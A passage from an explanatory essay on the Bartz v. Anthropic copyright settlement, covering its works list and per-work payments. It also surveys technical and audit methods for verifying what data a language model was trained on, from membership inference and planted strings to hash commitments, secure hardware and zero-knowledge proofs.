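Anthropic could check the draft list and add works. The $1.5 billion covered up to 500,000 works, so Anthropic could have added about 17,000 more at no extra cost. Class Counsel argue that its failure to do so suggests the list is fairly complete. This is reasonable evidence, because each added work would have protected Anthropic from another claim. But Anthropic would first have had to do the matching, and it may not have looked very hard.

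Authors can search the list by name, title, publisher, ISBN or ASIN, according to Penguin Random House's *Bartz v. Anthropic Copyright Settlement FAQ for Authors* (2026). More than a million people had visited the settlement website by March 2026. A book's inclusion on the list establishes that Anthropic downloaded a pirated copy of it, and the list names the libraries that the copies came from. No developer's public summary gives an author that information.

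A book's presence on the list doesn't show that Anthropic trained Claude on it. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Anthropic was paying authors after using pirated copies to train Claude. But in the settlement, Anthropic states that it didn't train any commercially released language model on any part of LibGen or PiLiMi. That statement doesn't cover Books3 or unreleased models. An author whose book is on the list knows that Anthropic copied it, but has only the company's word that it didn't train Claude on that copy.

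### What each author gets

The settlement pays the same amount for every claimed work. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026) calculates the first payment like this:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Money expected in the fund by mid-November 2026 | $1,083.0 million |
| Lawyers' fees for this stage | −$71.1 million |
| Legal expenses and awards to the lead plaintiffs | −$2.7 million |
| Reserve for future costs | −$18.2 million |
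| Left for copyright owners | $991.0 million |
| Number of claimed works | 449,731 |
| First payment per work | $2,203.56 |

Anthropic still owes $450 million plus interest. After lawyers' fees, that should add about $930 per work, for a total of a little over $3,100.

A self-published author who owns her rights keeps all of it. For most other books, the forms suggest an equal split between author and publisher, which Class Counsel's *Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Settlement* (2025) describes as common in publishing contracts. Either side can ask for a different split, and a neutral, court-appointed expert settles disputes. Textbooks have no default split because their contracts vary too much. A novelist with an ordinary publishing contract would get about $1,100 from the first payment.

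Suing together made the investigation affordable. The court accepted about $27 million as the value of the lawyers' time, or $56 for each work on the list. A novelist suing alone would need much of the same evidence but could recover the cost only through a claim over her own book.

### Who was left out

Anthropic downloaded around seven million works, according to *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) by Writer Beware, a site that warns authors about bad deals. The settlement list has less than 7% as many. Some of the downloads were duplicates, but the registration rule also excluded many books, including most foreign ones, because their publishers seldom register them in the US. The list also leaves out books that were only in Books3.

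Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, considered complaints about the settlement's list of works in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Several Italian publishers wanted her to add more works, and others objected to how the list treated books registered as a group. She refused to expand it, but emphasised that owners of unlisted works had given up nothing and could still sue.

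Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) mentions separate suits by the publisher Chicken Soup for the Soul and the journalist John Carreyrou. But suing is worth much less to an author who hadn't registered her book. She generally can't get the fixed damages that made the class action so threatening, and would have to prove her actual loss or Anthropic's profits from the copying.

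People on the list gave up only claims about past downloading and training. They can still sue over Claude's output and anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. The owners of 1,802 works opted out in time and kept all their claims. Owners had to decide by 9 February 2026, although some court filings had stayed sealed until 21 January. Martínez-Olguín thought the published rulings contained enough information for them to decide. She made an exception for an author in Mexico who first heard of the settlement from a friend the day after the deadline and later had a stroke.

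### Where the settlement stands

Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. The appeals since then concern only lawyers' fees, so they haven't stopped the payments. The first payments were expected in the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, and *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 28 November that they had started to arrive. Payments are delayed for works whose owners disagree about how to split the money. Anthropic must pay the last $450 million by 25 September 2027, or earlier if it raises enough money.

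Anthropic must also destroy its files from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, once it no longer has a legal duty to keep them as evidence. This gives authors some protection against further use of the pirated copies. But an author who isn't on the list may need those files to prove that Anthropic had her book. If she waits until they are gone, she may have to rely on old catalogues and any evidence that lawyers in other cases have saved.

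## Checking a claim without seeing the data

Authors have no way to check Anthropic's statement that it trained no released model on pirated copies of their books. Researchers have worked on two kinds of check that don't require a developer to publish its data. An author can test the finished model for signs that it was trained on her text, or the developer can use cryptography or special hardware to prove what it trained on. So far, neither can reliably show whether a model as large as Claude was trained on a particular book. An auditor who has promised confidentiality can often find out more than these checks reveal.

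### Guessing from a model's predictions

A membership inference test uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a particular text was in its training data. Most of these tests rely on the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text. For a text of *n* tokens,

loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, *p*₂ is the probability it gave to the second token given the first, and so on. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so an unusually low loss suggests that the developer trained on the text. The simplest test is to set a threshold and count every text with a lower loss as a member of the training set.

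Such a test has a true-positive rate, the share of used texts that it correctly identifies as training data, and a false-positive rate, the share of unused texts that it wrongly identifies as training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that an author who wants to convince a judge must show that her test has a low false-positive rate.

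Even a false positive rate of 1% can be far too high. If a collecting society tests a million works that a developer never used, it will wrongly accuse the developer of using 10,000 of them. If it also tests 1,000 works that the developer did use and detects half of them, only 500 of the 10,500 accusations will be right, or about one in 21.

A text can also have a low loss because it is easy to predict, even if the model wasn't trained on it. Min-K% Prob tries to correct for this by using only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. A model that wasn't trained on a blogger's plum cake recipe might still predict most of its words, but probably not the name of an aunt mentioned in it.

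### Why the early results looked too good

To measure how well a test works, researchers need some texts they know the developer used and some they know it didn't. Early studies often chose unused texts that were written after the model was trained. In WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, the used texts come from older Wikipedia articles and the unused ones from articles about events since the start of 2023.

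On this benchmark, Min-K% Prob scored about 0.7. The score is the chance that the test ranks a random text used in training above a random unused one, so guessing would score 0.5. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. It compared Wikipedia passages from the training data with similar passages that Pythia's developers had held back, and the score fell to about 0.5.

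They then replaced WikiMIA's older articles with some of the held-back passages. Pythia's developers hadn't trained on either group of texts, so the test should have found no difference, but it scored 0.7 again. The test had been distinguishing old articles from new ones, which differ in the events they mention and the words they use.

Other datasets have the same problem as WikiMIA. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) examined six datasets of books, papers and other texts that researchers had assembled after a model's training. In all six, a classifier that looked only at which words a text contained, without consulting the model, found strong differences between the texts used in training and those that were not. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reached the same conclusion, and found that a threshold chosen with newer texts ends up testing for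 a text's date.

An author would have the same problem in a real dispute. To show that the loss on her 2015 novel is suspiciously low, she has to compare it with the loss on books that the developer didn't use, and often the only books she can be sure it didn't use are too new for a fair comparison. She could compare texts published just before and just after the model's cutoff date, but that wouldn't test a novel from 2015. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the stated date may be wrong, and that the developer may have stopped collecting from her source long before it.

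They argue that better benchmarks wouldn't solve the problem. To measure the false-positive rate for her novel directly, someone would have to train the same model many times without the novel and see how often the loss on it was still low. Outsiders can't do that with a closed model, because they don't have the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the computing.

### Testing many passages together

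Dataset inference, the method that Maini and colleagues proposed, asks about a whole body of work instead of a single passage. A weak hint from each of several hundred passages can add up to strong evidence. For the novelist, it would work like this:

1. She collects passages from her published books, and comparable passages that she wrote but never released, such as rejected drafts.
2. Someone with access to the model's loss runs 52 different membership tests on half of the passages from each group.
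3. A simple statistical model learns which of the 52 best separate the published passages from the unpublished ones.
4. It uses those tests to score the other half of the passages.
5. A *t*-test, a standard way of comparing averages, shows whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain.

The researchers tried this on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights, using 20 kinds of text. With 1,000 passages, the method detected the training data every time, and about 100 passages were enough for more than half of the kinds of text. It produced no false positives when they compared two sets of text held back from training. They counted a result as positive if chance alone would produce it less than 10% of the time. That threshold is too lenient for a serious accusation, but many of their results were far stronger.

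The main difficulty is finding unpublished passages that closely resemble the published ones and have never been online. A final draft is usually better than a rejected one, so a model might predict the final draft more easily even if it was never trained on it. The plum cake blogger posts whatever she writes, so she may have no unpublished passages to use for comparison.

Publishing a book also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and might have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained only on Wikipedia would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because of all the articles about him. The comparison would then wrongly suggest that the developer had trained on the novels. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book is weak evidence that it was trained on the book, although some authors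 have relied on it in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

### Planting a random string

An author can avoid these problems if she plans ahead. Suppose she generates 1,000 random strings of letters and numbers, picks one at random and hides it in the code of her web page, where crawlers will find it but readers won't. After a developer releases a model, someone measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings, and the hidden string has the third-lowest.

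If the developer didn't train on her page, the published string is as likely to rank first as any of the 999 others, and equally likely to take any other rank. The chance that it comes in the top three is therefore 3 in 1,000 (*p* = 0.003). In general, if there are *N* strings and the published one comes in the top *k*, the false-positive rate is at most *k*/*N*. Nobody has to retrain the model or guess how it would have behaved without her page, and an author who wants stronger evidence can generate more strings.

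This works only if she chose the string at random and nobody copied it to other websites. Before she publishes the page, she should deposit a hash of the full list, with a note of which string she chose. Otherwise the developer could suggest that she chose the string after measuring the losses. If she tests twenty models, she should expect more flukes than if she tests one.

A model may not learn a string that appears only once in trillions of tokens. In 2024 some of the researchers behind *SoK* planted strings they called copyright traps in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on the books. They couldn't detect medium-length traps repeated 100 times. Longer traps repeated 1,000 times gave a score of 0.75. A blogger might be able to publish that many copies, but a novelist can't put a meaningless string on every page. The software that extracts a page's main text may also remove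 the string, and a developer that wanted to avoid detection could filter out random-looking text.

A watermark spreads the signal through ordinary text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and a language model writes or rewrites the text with slightly more green words than usual. A model trained on enough of this text starts to favour green words too. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a passage with 28 green tokens, where a human writer would have used about nine. A count that high would occur by chance less than once in a trillion passages.

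Detection can work when only 5% of the training text has the watermark. But 5% of Larkspur's 5 trillion tokens would be 250 billion, more than any novelist has written. Shen and colleagues suggest a more realistic use, in which AI companies watermark their models' output to find out whether competitors train on it.

### Which tests work on a closed model

Most of these tests need the model's loss, which a chatbot that returns only text doesn't reveal. Anyone can calculate it for a model with downloadable weights, such as Llama.

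| Test | What the tester needs | Possible with only a chatbot's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | The loss, and similar texts that the developer didn't use | No |
| Strongest membership tests | The loss, and extra models trained with and without the text | No |
| Dataset inference | The loss, and similar unpublished text | No |
| Planted strings | The loss on every string | No |
| Watermark | Answers, and a great deal of watermarked text in the training data | Yes |
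| Comparing continuations | Answers, and similar texts that the developer didn't use | Yes |
| Getting the model to recite the text | Answers | Yes |

Maini and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, could get access to the model's loss and run the test for the author. A court could presumably order this too, and the test would reveal much less than letting an expert search the training data.

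Tests that compare continuations don't need this help. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) gives the model the beginning of a text, collects several continuations and measures how many phrases they share with the real continuation. The paper acknowledges that two of the benchmarks it uses, WikiMIA and a newer version of it, probably have the problem with dates. More overlap than usual may also just mean that many websites quote the text.

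Recitation is stronger evidence that a model was trained on a text. Zhang and colleagues accept it as proof if the passage is long, perhaps 50 tokens, and hard to guess, and if the prompt doesn't reveal it. But a model that fails to recite a novel may still have been trained on it.

The best results since 2025 are still modest. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues used one of the strongest known tests, which involves training many extra models with and without the texts in question. On models with up to a billion weights, it beat guessing but scored below 0.7 in realistic conditions. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found no meaningful signal from ordinary membership tests on text that appeared only a few times in the training data. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) notes that in the most realistic situation, an auditor has one finished model and can't train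 others, and so can't use the strongest tests.

These tests are therefore best for deciding where to look. A suspicious result might justify questioning the developer or asking a court for an inspection, but it shouldn't settle the matter unless it comes from recitation or well-designed planted strings.

### Committing to a dataset

The developer is in a much better position to prove what it used. It can start by publishing a hash of its dataset before training begins. The hash reveals nothing useful about the text but would expose any later change to the dataset.

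If the developer arranges the hashes in a tree, it can also answer questions about single documents. It hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, which it publishes. To prove that a document is in the dataset, it shows the document's hash and the other hashes needed to recalculate the published one. If Larkspur has 5 billion documents, that takes 33 hashes, and the novelist learns nothing about the other documents.

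But the published hash proves only that the dataset existed. Larkspur could publish the hash of a collection of licensed text and then train on pirated books, so it also has to show that it trained the model on the hashed data and nothing else.

### Retraining parts of the model

The most direct check is to train the model again and compare the results, but that would double the cost. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes repeating only small parts of the training. The developer gives an auditor the data, the training code and the checkpoints, copies of the model's weights saved at regular intervals. The auditor then makes three checks.

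In one scheme, the auditor starts by checking the order of the training data. The developer combines the hashes of all its documents into a single number, which determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it trains on the documents. If the developer swaps one document for another, the order changes completely. This makes it extremely hard to finish training and then invent a different dataset that would have led to the same weights.

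Next, the auditor looks for traces of each part of the data. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on, so its loss on a document should drop at the first checkpoint after it trains on that document and then drift back up. This pattern breaks if a developer invents a checkpoint or splices two training runs together. When the auditor samples 1% of the data, these new tests add about 1.3% to the compute used for training.

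Finally, the auditor reruns any suspicious stretch of training between two checkpoints and compares the resulting weights with the originals. They won't match exactly, because calculations vary slightly between chips, but they should be close.

The researchers tested this mainly on GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and checked the loss pattern on Pythia models with up to a billion weights. In one experiment, they secretly added computer code to one stretch of training, where it made up 5% of the data. The weights changed more than expected during that stretch, and retraining confirmed the difference.

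A single book is much harder to detect. A novel of 120,000 tokens makes up about 0.0000024% of Larkspur's data. If the auditor retrains ten stretches out of 1,000, she has a 1% chance of picking the one with the novel, and even then the change may be too small to notice. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily in the later stages of training. There, the model produces much of its own training data during training, so nobody can hash the data in advance.

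### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor can then sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it ran. If the program trains a model and hashes everything it reads, the statement can connect the finished weights to a particular dataset without revealing either.

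Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built such a system with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip. Large datasets don't fit in the sealed memory, so the program has to read documents from an ordinary disk in random order. An ordinary hash of everything it read would depend on that order. *PAL\*M* instead turns each document, together with its position in the dataset, into a large number and multiplies the numbers together. The product is the same in any reading order, but it changes if someone alters a document.

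They used the system to train GPT-2 from scratch and to fine-tune models with up to 8 billion weights. It added less than 11% to the time for common operations, though calculating statistics on a large dataset stored on disk took over 40% longer. These figures don't include the time added by running the hardware in its secure mode.

The slowdown from secure mode seems to be shrinking. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that secure mode made training on four chips 8.68 times slower on average, because the chips exchange results constantly and secure mode encrypts every message. The largest version of GPT-2 trained 41.6 times slower, but three times slower after the researchers grouped the messages into bigger batches.

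In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of only 10 to 13% on a single machine with eight newer chips, using models of about 41 and 43 billion weights. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in this technology. Developers train the largest models on thousands of chips in many machines, and the messages between machines could add to the slowdown.

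Security is a bigger concern than speed. Engineers designed secure mode mainly to protect a customer's data from the company that runs the servers. Here the developer may own the servers and might also want to cheat. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave physical attacks out of their analysis, but a dishonest developer could open its own machines. In October 2025 researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract attestation signing keys from recent servers. It would therefore be safer to run the training in a data centre that the developer doesn't control.

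### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The developer would commit to its data and weights, write the training calculation as a huge set of equations, and produce a short proof that it knows numbers satisfying all of them. Anyone could check the proof, often in under a second, without having to trust a chip manufacturer.

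Producing the proof is the slow part. Training consists of many thousands of steps, and Kaizen, a system from 2024, needed 882 seconds to prove one step for an image model with 10.1 million weights, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

Proofs take less computation for a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of this training takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to pretraining, a two-month run would take more than 160 years to prove on the same hardware.

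*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports only 17 to 31 seconds per step with a different system, so a run of 10,000 steps would take about two to four days. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a fine-tuned model to a dataset that some authority has signed. For example, a collecting society might sign an archive it had licensed. But these methods don't prove what data the original model was trained on, and most contributors' work is in that pretraining data.

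Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by having the developer prove only the finished model's loss on a text. The developer first commits to the weights, and an auditor then chooses the text. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, the proof takes about 131 seconds, plus roughly half an hour to commit to the weights once. The researchers estimated these times by measuring the main parts of the calculation separately and adding them up.

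This proof alone doesn't show what the developer trained on, because a low loss could have any of the innocent explanations described above. It would be more useful with planted strings. The author could send Larkspur her 1,000 strings and get a proven loss for each, then run the ranking test without seeing the weights or having to trust Larkspur's figures. At 131 seconds each, the proofs would take about a day and a half on one chip, though short strings should take less time. She would still need some assurance that the model Larkspur committed to is the one it sells.

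### What even a perfect proof would leave open

Cryptographic proofs depend on exact matches, but most contributors care about more than exact copies. If the novelist sends in her manuscript and Larkspur trained on a scan with one misread letter, the hashes will differ, and Larkspur could truthfully prove that her file isn't in its dataset.

Searching for shared phrases tolerates more changes to a text than comparing hashes does, but it also misses paraphrases. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers got models to complete passages word for word after training on data that shared no phrases with those passages. A developer could therefore disguise a text, train on the disguised version and still pass a phrase search. Shen and colleagues think hashes may be most useful for information with only one exact form, such as metadata and the time of training.

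A commitment also can't show that the developer got the data lawfully. A bought e-book and a pirated copy may contain exactly the same text, in which case they have the same hash. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a collection of novels that other researchers had scraped from the self-publishing site Smashwords. Their hardware can attest that they trained the model on BookCorpus, but it can't show whether any of the novelists agreed.

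Hashing the provenance record along with the text doesn't solve this, because the hash would preserve a false entry just as well as a true one.

### An auditor bound to secrecy

A human auditor can examine what a proof leaves out. She can search for misspelled and translated copies, read licences and invoices, question the engineers, and compare the dates in the crawl log with the date of a website's opt-out. If she finds a pirate library's name in a folder, she can recognise it as a sign that the data may include pirated works.

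*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would supply training data and check that developers had used nothing else. The trust could do the checking itself or hire outsiders legally bound to secrecy.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way to reveal even less. The auditor holds only hashes of the data and weights. The developer loads the real files onto computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection or permanent storage. The computers check the files against the hashes, run the auditor's tests and give her only the results. This would protect most trade secrets, but she couldn't browse the files and notice something she hadn't thought to test for.

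An auditor can also check how accurately a developer answers contributors' questions. Suppose Larkspur runs a search service for authors. The auditor picks 300 works at random from past enquiries, searches the data herself and compares her results with Larkspur's answers. If all 300 match, she can be 95% confident that Larkspur gets fewer than 1% of such enquiries wrong. This check is much easier than proving anything about the training, and its result is closer to what the novelist wants to know.

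The auditor's main problem is that Larkspur may not show her everything. Experts in lawsuits have the same problem, but an auditor who starts before the crawl can test for missing records. With the owners' permission, she puts distinctive passages on a few dozen websites. If a site's server log shows that Larkspur's crawler fetched a passage, that passage should be either in the dataset or in the log of pages that the filter removed. If it is in neither, the records are incomplete. This test would miss data that Larkspur bought or downloaded in bulk, so she would also have to look at payments and network traffic.

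The technical methods are useful, but they aren't enough on their own. A hash deposited before training stops the developer from preparing a cleaner dataset for the audit, and retraining a few randomly chosen stretches of the training run makes it riskier to hide a large source. Neither requires secure chips or a thousandfold increase in computing.

The public still has to trust the auditor, whereas anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof. That trust will be weak if the developer chooses her, pays her and can replace her after a critical report. A regulator could appoint her instead and charge the developer for the work. The auditor could then tell the novelist whether the book was in the data and where the copy came from, while keeping the rest of the dataset confidential.
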